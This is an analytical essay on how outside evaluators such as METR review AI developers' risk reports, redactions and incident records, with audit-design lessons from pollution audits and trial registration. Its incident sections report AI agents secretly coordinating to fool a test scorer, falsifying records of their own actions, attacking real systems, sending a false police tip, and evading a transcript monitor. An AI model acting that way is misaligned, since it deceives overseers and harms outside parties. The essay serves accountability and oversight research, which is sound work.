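If lawyers run a company's internal inquiry after an incident, some of the most useful records may be privileged, and the exclusion of legally privileged material could keep them from an evaluator. Companies often involve lawyers when they expect to be sued, so this can happen even when the developer has no bad motives. An evaluator could ask for the underlying logs, which exist independently of the lawyers' inquiry.

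### How METR vouched for redactions

A reviewer that has seen the full document can tell readers whether the redacted parts matter. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by four criteria: what kind of material the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the redacted material affected METR's disagreements with the report.

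Anthropic had removed details about its training methods, training data filtering, differences between its models and the status of its internal research. METR considered the redactions reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred. Only the redactions about differences between models were material to METR's assessment. They included an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Claude Opus 4 than an earlier model. After METR recommended summarising this material, the public report disclosed that Anthropic had shared such an estimate with METR.

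METR could vouch for Anthropic's decision to withhold the estimate, but couldn't directly verify the estimate itself. METR also couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist. It tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR's private questions led Anthropic to correct an important answer. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer limited to checking redactions might not have asked for those details.

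METR also criticised how Anthropic labelled its redactions. In its March 2026 review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR examined five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property, but METR said one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought the label should also mention the company's operational security. METR accepted all five redactions on balance, but said Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

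A developer can also leave evidence out of a report without marking a redaction. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report had no redactions, but it relied heavily on private tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR gave its opinion on marked redactions but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to exclude this unmarked evidence. In March, it had taken the same approach to information from private correspondence.

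METR did make one unmarked gap public. In its report, Anthropic counted all 16 survey answers about replacing an entry-level researcher as negative, but it told METR privately that one employee had never directly answered the question. METR published this and called the report's summary inaccurate. It also published a second review that took account of the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but recommended that readers use the original (METR, 2026). Readers could compare the two versions to see which faults Anthropic had agreed to fix only after criticism.

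Anthropic's formal control over these reviews changed little until November 2026.

| METR's review | Anthropic's rights over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review before publication, with an informal understanding that this was only to protect secrets | No changes |
| March 2026 | Veto and redaction | METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
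| 20 October 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| 5 November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

The review of 20 October came out five days after Anthropic announced its new terms, but the old terms still applied because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers earlier. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. They expected different terms in future.

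METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much more private data. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. But METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

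These reviews show that Anthropic tolerates criticism of its evidence and reasoning, but not how it would respond to a finding that its models were too dangerous to use. In October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks it reviewed were low. Anthropic would have had much more to gain from a veto if METR had concluded that they were high.

### Redactions that the evaluator can challenge

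Anthropic's terms for METR limit redactions in two ways. Anthropic can redact only information in preset categories, and METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. A simple model shows why both limits are useful.

Suppose redacting a passage is worth s to the developer for protecting a secret and e for avoiding embarrassment. The evaluator publicly challenges a redaction if e is greater than s, and the developer loses 8 when challenged. When a challenge is certain, the developer therefore redacts only if s + e is greater than 8. With neither limit, it would redact all five passages in the table.

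| Passage | Secret (s) | Embarrassment (e) | Challenges only | Categories only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valuable training method | 20 | 0 | Redacts | Redacts | Redacts |
| A lapse in monitoring | 0 | 6 | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| A lapse whose description reveals a minor secret | 1 | 6 | Publishes | Redacts | Publishes |
| A serious danger, with no secret involved | 0 | 50 | Redacts | Publishes | Publishes |
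| A serious danger that depends on a valuable secret | 20 | 50 | Redacts | Redacts | Redacts |

The threat of a challenge stops the developer from using a minor secret as an excuse to redact an embarrassing passage, but it can't deter the developer from hiding a very damaging one. Category limits prevent that if the passage contains no secret. Under a contract with both category limits and the threat of a challenge, the developer keeps its valuable training method private and publishes three of the four embarrassing passages.

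In the hardest case, the evaluator can't publish the evidence, but it can still publish its conclusion if the developer has no veto. Suppose readers think a serious danger is 10% likely, and the evaluator would report it 80% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. Even without the evidence, a report would raise readers' estimate to 64%. That might prompt regulators or customers to ask questions, though the developer could still dispute a claim that nobody else can check.

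The right to challenge redactions is less useful if the evaluator is reluctant to use it. Suppose 20% of redactions are unjustified. If an evaluator challenges 90% of those and 5% of the justified ones, an unchallenged redaction has only a 3% chance of being unjustified. If the evaluator wants to preserve a good relationship and challenges just 30% of the unjustified redactions and no others, the chance is 15%, so readers learn little from the lack of a challenge. This is a practical concern, because METR has acknowledged that it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions in its early 2026 pilot.

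Challenging a redaction can also leak information, as METR's original wording about Claude Opus 4.6 might have done. If an evaluator says that a redaction hides an important fact about computing power, competitors may guess that fact. Vaguer challenges are safer for the developer but tell readers less.

For ordinary trade secrets, the combination should suit both sides. The developer keeps information that would help its rivals, and the evaluator can defend its conclusions. It works less well for limits on access, because an evaluator can't challenge the redaction of something it never saw. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. The resulting report might have no redactions. Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess, and under METR's October proposal, developers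 would be open about limits on access. If an evaluator could also publish each refused request and the developer's reason, readers could judge refusals the same way they judge redactions.

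## How access widened in two incident investigations

In 2026 METR agreed to investigate attacks that AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had made on real computer systems. In both cases, the company eventually collected far more records than it had at first. These investigations differ from the evaluation of a new model because the incidents had already happened and were publicly known. METR could be sure that evidence existed, but not that the companies had found all of it.

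### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and most of the attackers seem to have been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

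Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a dated account of each visit. The main evidence was the agents' message board and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

| Visit | What OpenAI provided | What the investigators could conclude |
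|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message board entries; on request, about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Little with confidence, because they didn't know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | More time, answers about how staff had selected the data, and over four times the computing capacity for analysis | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
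| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, and more computing capacity | Who wrote and read which messages, and that some agents had falsified records of their own actions |

OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It could have ended the process after the first or second visit by not inviting the investigators back. The investigators could also have stopped and written up what they had, subject to OpenAI's redactions. OpenAI had agreed from the start that their report could describe the scope and terms of their work, so it would have been hard for OpenAI to end the process without readers finding out.

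On 3 August, after the first visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed list of further data that would show whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They offered to continue without the data if their report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option, saying the complete data would take substantial extra time to put together. By 12 August, however, OpenAI had collected a much fuller set of transcripts and invited the investigators back to study them.

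Between those dates, the investigators had measured the gap. They took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which were about the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote those 15. They found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more closely and found the writers of six.

Even six is far too few for a nearly complete set. If the transcripts had covered 90% of the activity and the search had missed nothing, the chance of finding six or fewer of the 15 writers would have been about three in a million. But a sample of 15 is too small to determine the true share, since a set covering half the activity would give six or fewer about 30% of the time. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated the share at roughly 30%.

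A measurement like this could change a developer's decision. Suppose the developer rates the burden of collecting the missing records at 3. If a published warning that the data may be incomplete would harm its credibility by 2 on the same scale, it accepts the warning. If the warning says that about 70% of the activity is missing, the harm rises to 5, so it collects the records. This fits OpenAI's behaviour in August, but OpenAI may simply have needed those days to collect the data.

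On the third visit, the investigators repeated their test with the larger set. They found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely agent behind six more. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because some transcripts were incomplete, the data captured a little over 90% of the board's activity.

The investigators could use the message board to check for missing transcripts. If OpenAI had withheld the transcript of an agent that posted often, the board would have contained messages that matched no transcript. But the board's records also came from OpenAI, so this check could not detect a missing transcript if the agent's messages had been removed too. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

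With the fuller data, the investigators could now trace how the attack grew out of large shared projects to fool the scorer. They also learned that a word they had taken for a stage in one of these projects was part of an agent's name. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents had made while experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer. All the false entries the investigators found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Even when a developer hands over its logs unchanged, its models may already have altered them.

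### What OpenAI kept out of the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. This excluded two related events that OpenAI had described publicly. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

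The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. On 28 July, a day before the agreement, METR had published its view of what such an investigation should cover, so readers can see what the agreement left out. The investigators did not ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned repairs were also out of scope.

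About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not run the internal model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done but could not test whether it would do the same under different circumstances.

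The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. There was too much text for three people to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have detected it.

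OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, while the investigators' private report had over 100. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model, citing intellectual property. The investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after feedback from OpenAI. They said the report noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

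Critics accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. They wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and they wanted the law to require this if necessary.

The investigators had disclosed most of these restrictions themselves. They also said that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions and called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI attributed its limits mainly to the time needed to rebuild the data and the need to protect its intellectual property.

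The critics have a strong case about the scope and the published text, which OpenAI could restrict, but a weaker one about the findings within that scope, because the investigators checked whether their data was complete and published conclusions embarrassing to OpenAI. In their report, the investigators also don't vouch for OpenAI's own account, which OpenAI published the same day, 26 August. OpenAI drew on their work to write that account, but they had not seen it before publication.

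### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own tests in July, after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. In each, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up left it connected, and it broke into real systems. Anthropic said its usual safeguards, which were off during the tests, would have blocked the behaviour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

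In August, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for METR when they noticed a group of transcripts that the first search had missed. These came from tests that also had internet access, and one contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. At this point, Anthropic had announced no signed agreement with METR. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said only that the company was planning to work with METR on an independent review.

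Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, disclosed the fourth incident and announced the agreement with METR. Anthropic had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

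The search found the four known incidents again, which is a useful check, but four are too few to show how many others it might have missed. A search that overlooked 30% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time. The September result also depends on what counts as similar severity. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had tried to break into or meddle with US government websites, and that one had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. These cases are consistent with the September result if Anthropic considers them less severe.

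Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them "closer to operational failures" and said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

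The fourth incident did not cause this change. Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment of it, and the main experiments covered the three incidents it already knew about. Researchers restarted the models partway through the transcripts of those three incidents and changed the evidence given to them. Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, behaved much the same as the evidence that it was attacking real systems became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The investigators at OpenAI could not run this kind of experiment on the internal model.

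Further tests qualified the July assurance about safeguards. Filters on one of Anthropic's public models would have blocked the three incidents, but a new monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check part of this analysis. The company found no single root cause in the models' training.

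### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR started from much broader terms than OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Initial period | Two days | Eight weeks |
| How it could be extended | By OpenAI's invitation | By mutual agreement |
| Transcripts from outside the incident period | Out of scope | Included |
| Access to staff | Nine researchers, at the investigators' request | Employees may share confidential information |
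| Findings published by 23 November 2026 | Yes, on 26 August | No |

Anthropic said it intended to give METR "as much time as it deems necessary", but an extension needs both sides' consent, so either could end the work after eight weeks. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November.

The terms Anthropic announced for METR in October also cover incident assessments, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. But the report on these incidents may not be published under those terms, since the review METR published in November was not.

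METR had listed no report on Anthropic's incidents by 23 November. It had published reviews of Anthropic's risk report, such as the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, and the results of an 11-week investigation into how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the investigation was separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

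The lack of a report is weak evidence of a problem. METR may have extended its work or may still be writing it up, and even the much shorter OpenAI investigation took ten days from the last visit to publication. For now, almost all of the public account of the Anthropic incidents comes from Anthropic.

### Why the companies went further

The best-supported explanation for OpenAI's third invitation is that the investigators had found a gap in the data. They measured how much was missing, OpenAI confirmed the measurement, and the new data filled most of the gap. The second invitation also followed the investigators' questions about how OpenAI had selected the transcripts, though the wish for more time with the message board would have been reason enough.

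Before METR had the transcripts, Anthropic itself found that its first search had a gap. METR's coming review may have made the company look harder, since a reviewer with the same records might have found the fourth incident, and disclosing it first would then have been safer. But a company that simply wanted to know what its models had done would have acted the same way.

Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be motivated by fear of discovery or by a wish to know the facts. If a company with the first motive would widen its search 90% of the time, and one with the second would do so 80% of the time, seeing a wider search raises the probability of the first motive only from 50% to 53%. It would be more informative to see what the company did when no outside review was scheduled. Anthropic's July search is closer to this, but it came after OpenAI's disclosure had drawn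 attention to the problem.

Public pressure was high throughout both investigations. It could explain why the companies invited METR at all, but not why OpenAI declined to assemble more data in early August and then provided it two weeks later. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR two weeks after the OpenAI report came out, so it may have felt pressure to match its competitor. But Anthropic had already begun gathering transcripts for METR in August, and the dates of their first talks are not public.

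Growing trust is harder to identify. OpenAI raised the investigators' computing capacity tenfold over the three visits and showed them more than a thousand full transcripts, which suggests it was comfortable letting them see its secrets. But it kept its right to redact throughout and was still using it on 24 August, two days before publication. If trust grew, it affected what the investigators could see more than what they could publish.

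OpenAI also seems to have wanted to learn from the investigation. Its own inquiry was still under way, and its report drew on the investigators' findings. OpenAI tested the completeness of the transcripts on a larger sample than theirs, which measured more precisely how much was missing. A company interested only in appearances would have had less reason to do this. But OpenAI excluded the questions about training and repairs, whose answers might have been most useful to outsiders.

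In a related incident, the evaluator held the evidence from the start. The UK AI Security Institute was running its own test of Mythos 5 in July when the model attacked a real software project. The institute reported the attack on 4 August, and both it and Anthropic published analyses on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Anthropic could not have hidden the incident from the institute, but it could choose how much to add to the institute's account.

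### What a developer learns by preparing evidence

The transcript of Anthropic's fourth incident had been in the company's records since January, but Anthropic discovered what it contained only while preparing evidence for METR. This doesn't fit most models of staged disclosure, which assume that a developer knows what evidence it has and chooses how much to show.

Preparing evidence for an outsider is a different task from searching internally, so it can turn up facts that the internal search missed. Anthropic designed its first search so that it could disclose incidents quickly. To give METR a usable set of transcripts, staff had to work out which tests to include, and in doing so they found a mistake about which tests had internet access. OpenAI had a similar problem. It had picked its first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and it measured how much that search had missed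 only after the investigators raised the question, though it may already have suspected that the set was incomplete.

This effect makes preparation valuable even if the evaluator never publishes anything. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's records contain a serious incident the developer doesn't know about. A quick search would find it half the time, so a clean result lowers the chance to 11%. If preparing the records for an outsider would reveal half of the incidents the quick search missed, finding nothing during preparation lowers the chance to 6%.

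It also changes what an evaluator should infer from an omission. Suppose 80% of developers are honest, and dishonest ones omit a serious incident from their first report 90% of the time. If honest developers always knew about their incidents, an omission would prove dishonesty. If they overlook them 30% of the time, a developer that omitted one is still 57% likely to be honest. Anthropic's July count of three was wrong, but the company seems to have believed it. This is more plausible because the company later reported the mistake itself.

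Developers may also be reluctant to prepare records because they might find an incident. Suppose a developer would lose 20 if it found and disclosed an incident, and 60 if the incident came out later some other way. Preparing the records is in its interest only if an undiscovered incident has more than a one in three chance of coming out anyway. A developer that thinks its old records will stay private may prefer to give the evaluator a summary it has already written, which requires no new search. The evaluator can make it harder for the developer to avoid a search by asking for the underlying records and an explanation of how staff selected them.

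## Audit rules that rely less on developers' promises

An evaluator can ask a developer for its underlying records, but under most of today's agreements the developer can refuse. Laws and audit rules can forbid refusal or discourage it. They can also change the incentives of evaluators and of the developer's staff.

| Rule | Incentive it changes |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer chooses and pays the evaluator | The evaluator's wish to please the developer |
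| The developer registers tests before running them | The developer's gain from picking the most flattering test or measure afterwards |
| Random checks | The developer's gain from preparing only for what it knows the evaluator will examine, and the evaluator's gain from careless work |
| Penalties for omission | The developer's gain from hiding a bad result |
| Protected channels for staff | Employees' fear of speaking up |
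| Compulsory disclosure | The developer's freedom to stay silent |

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, a court order required highly polluting plants to arrange and pay for a yearly outside audit. Plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), often less than the measurements would have cost. They could do this even though auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

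Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. In 2009 and 2010 they moved about half of 473 plants to new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
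- An independent technical team made unannounced visits to retake a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the independent ones.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut this false reporting by 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once also reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

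Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of soot and dust readings as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), while the independent team found only 19% in that range. Under the new rules, the auditors reported 39% in that range and the independent team found 14%, so some misreporting probably remained.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants reduced it most, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. More honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had been unable or unwilling to act on them.

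The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The changes probably reinforced one another. Suppose an auditor that reports a violation has a 60% chance of losing future work worth 10, and that taking real measurements costs 2 more than inventing them. Honesty then costs the auditor 8 on average. If rechecks catch a fifth of false reports, the penalty for being caught must be at least 40 to make honesty worthwhile. When the plant can't choose its auditor, honesty costs only the extra 2 for measuring, and a penalty of 10 is enough.

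A longer report on the same experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), estimates that the new system cost about $580 more per plant each year. It tentatively values the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant, but says both figures are too uncertain to prove a net benefit.

### What carries over to AI

The same basic conflict of interest arises when an AI developer can choose its evaluator, and the Gujarat results suggest that qualifications and limits on repeat business do little to remove it. Illinois has passed a law that will require yearly audits of large AI developers. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), the developer hires the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the results. An auditor that wants next year's contract still has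 a reason to be lenient.

A central fund would matter less for METR, which takes no payment from developers, than for evaluators that developers pay, such as Faculty. Having a third party assign evaluators could matter for both kinds, because a developer could no longer replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

Random assignment would be harder in AI, though. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed. AI has a handful of leading developers and few evaluators able to assess them. Those evaluators also have different specialities, so a random draw could assign biologists to test a model's hacking skills.

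Rechecking an AI evaluation is also harder than rechecking a pollution reading. A second team can measure the same chimney a week later and compare the result with a legal limit, but two honest evaluators can study the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous. If evaluators earned a bonus for matching the second opinion, they might report what they expect the second evaluator to conclude. Rechecks suit results that someone can reproduce, such as test scores or incident counts from a set of logs. For these rechecks, the developer would have to keep the records and the exact version of the model that was evaluated.

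Suppose a developer reports 50 test results, of which three are misleading. An evaluator that reruns ten of them at random has about a 50% chance of catching at least one of the three. If the developer knows in advance which ten, it can make sure those ten are sound. And if the evaluator draws its sample from the developer's list, it will never find a test the developer left off.

Reform may also achieve less among evaluators like METR than it did in Gujarat. The experiment covered small private audit firms, while engineering colleges and similar institutions audited the largest plants. Duflo and colleagues suspect that these institutions misreported less because they cared more about their reputations. Nonprofits like METR and government institutes probably resemble the colleges more than the small firms. That could change if compulsory audits create a large market and commercial auditors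 compete for it.

### Registering tests in advance

Medical researchers could once measure many outcomes in a drug trial and emphasise the one that looked best. Registration makes this harder because researchers have to name the main outcome in advance.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

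This before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, because the sample is small and other things changed around 2000. Routine heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add much, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found some other explanations less convincing. For example, about the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods.

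Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the 57% rate in the earlier trials.

AI developers have at least as much room as drug trial sponsors to choose how they test and what they report. Before testing, developers could register the model version, the tools and prompts, the number of runs and the score that would count as dangerous. Someone would have to enforce this, since many drug trial sponsors miss the legal deadline for reporting results.

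McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a standard for what a developer should report about tests of chemical and biological dangers. Among other things, it asks the developer to state:

- which results would show that the model has a dangerous ability, or that it doesn't
- the exact model version, and which safeguards were on during the test
- how many times the developer ran the test, and how uncertain the results are
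- what evidence would have disproved its conclusion, and whether it registered this beforehand
- how long it had to interpret the results before release

Some of these details could help an attacker. STREAM recommends that the developer show those to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in its own report.

STREAM would make it much harder to present a weak test as a strong one. But it judges how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, and its checklist covers only the tests in the report. A developer could follow it closely and still leave out a bad result. A register would help readers notice the omission, as long as the developer had to enter every test of a given kind.

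### Random tests and what developers learn from them

A developer that knows which tasks an evaluator will use can train its model for those tasks and neglect others that matter as much. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 machine learning conference NeurIPS, models this problem. In the paper, the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, while the developer knows others from its private tests.

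The paper proves that no fixed, published test can guarantee the best outcome if it leaves out tasks that matter. The evaluator can do better by announcing that it will draw tasks at random from a secret list. Because the developer doesn't know how little the evaluator knows, it has to prepare for everything it thinks might be on the list, which may include dangers the evaluator has never thought of.

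This advantage shrinks with repetition, because the developer sees which tasks come up. Suppose the evaluator draws k tasks in each round, and N tasks matter in total. If the developer starts with an accurate idea of what matters, the loss to society after t rounds, as a share of the most it could be, is at most:

kt / (kt + N)

A smaller k slows the leak but makes each score less reliable. The table assumes that 1,000 tasks matter and that the model passes about half of those it is given. The last column also assumes that the evaluator corrects a tenth of its mix of tasks each round to cover what it had been missing.

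| Tasks drawn per round | Typical error in the score | Maximum loss after 5 rounds | Maximum loss after 20 rounds | Long-run maximum with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 11% | 33% | 20% |
| 100 | 5 points | 33% | 67% | 50% |

These are upper limits, not predictions, but they show the trade-off. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the error in the score and lets the developer learn the test four times as fast. An evaluator can use more tasks if it updates them quickly. It could find gaps in its tests from incident reports, for example, or by checking which languages and skills they cover too little.

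Simulations based on 48 AI models' scores on a public benchmark followed the same pattern. The loss kept growing without corrections, but rose at first and then fell when corrections were made. Truong and colleagues point out that many benchmark owners combine the two worst practices by publishing every task and rarely adding new ones. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

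Outsiders can't easily check whether secret tests are fair. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing its passing standard and its method while keeping the tasks secret. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly recommends withholding a large part of any test set, so that developers can't train on it, and describing how the evaluator built and checked the hidden part.

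The benefit of secrecy also depends on what the developer believes. A developer that has worked with an evaluator for years, or hired its former staff, may guess the list fairly well, and randomness would then add little.

### When privacy makes some harms harder to see

Audits of how people use AI may involve private data. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, consider audits that protect this data with differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to limit what they reveal about any one person. The auditor has a fixed privacy budget, and using more of it to measure one kind of harm accurately makes the figures for other harms noisier. The auditor also has limited capacity to follow up on its findings.

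In the model, the developer sees how the auditor has divided its budget and follow-up capacity. It then works hardest on the harms that the audit will show most clearly, because those are likely to get it into trouble.

The paper gives an example with three kinds of harm, each of size 1 before the developer does anything. One is three times as important as either of the others. The auditor can treat all three equally, or give the most important one 60% of its follow-up capacity and 80% of its privacy budget.

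| | Equal attention | Focus on the important harm |
|---|---|---|
| Important harm that remains | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Each lesser harm that remains | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Total, counting the important harm three times | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Total, counting each harm once | 2.51 | 2.59 |

Focusing on the important harm makes society better off by the auditor's own weighting, but it makes things worse for the people who suffer the lesser harms and slightly raises the unweighted total harm. A larger privacy budget would ease this trade-off by making every figure more accurate, but it would protect the people in the data less.

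An auditor also should not always look hardest where harm is currently greatest. Burnat and Davidson give a counterexample with two equally large harms, in which the auditor does better by moving some of its privacy budget to the one that is harder to measure. In their simulations with unequally important harms, an auditor that anticipated the developer's response reduced their measure of poorly observed harm by 13% to 20% more than one that allocated its budget by importance alone.

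Burnat and Davidson do not claim that anyone already audits AI harms this way, or that real developers respond as their model predicts. Their model covers only a single audit whose plan the developer can see. Truong and colleagues' results suggest that an auditor might do better by keeping part of its plan secret, for example by occasionally focusing entirely on a neglected harm.

### Penalties for omission and protection for staff

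The Gujarat researchers also tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. For a random half of a larger sample of plants, they raised the average from 1.4 inspections a year to 3.1. In preliminary results, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator cited these plants more than twice as often, but did not impose costly sanctions, such as closure, significantly more often, and that pollution did not fall significantly. Extra checks may have little effect when plants have no reason to expect serious consequences.

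Protecting staff who report omissions can raise the chance of detection, which lowers the penalty needed for deterrence. Suppose a developer would gain $60 million by hiding a bad result and launching on time. If inspectors catch 20% of such omissions, the penalty must be at least $300 million. If protected staff would independently report 40% of them, the overall chance of detection rises to 52%, and a penalty of about $115 million is enough.

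Current fines are far smaller. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum fine under the Illinois law at $3 million. In the example, a fine of that size would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. Most of the deterrence would have to come from lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity.

The law also has to define the offence carefully. From January 2027, Illinois will prohibit material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a developer's own safety framework. That may not cover selective disclosure. A regulator could require a senior executive to sign a statement that the list of tests is complete, so that leaving out a test would make the statement false.

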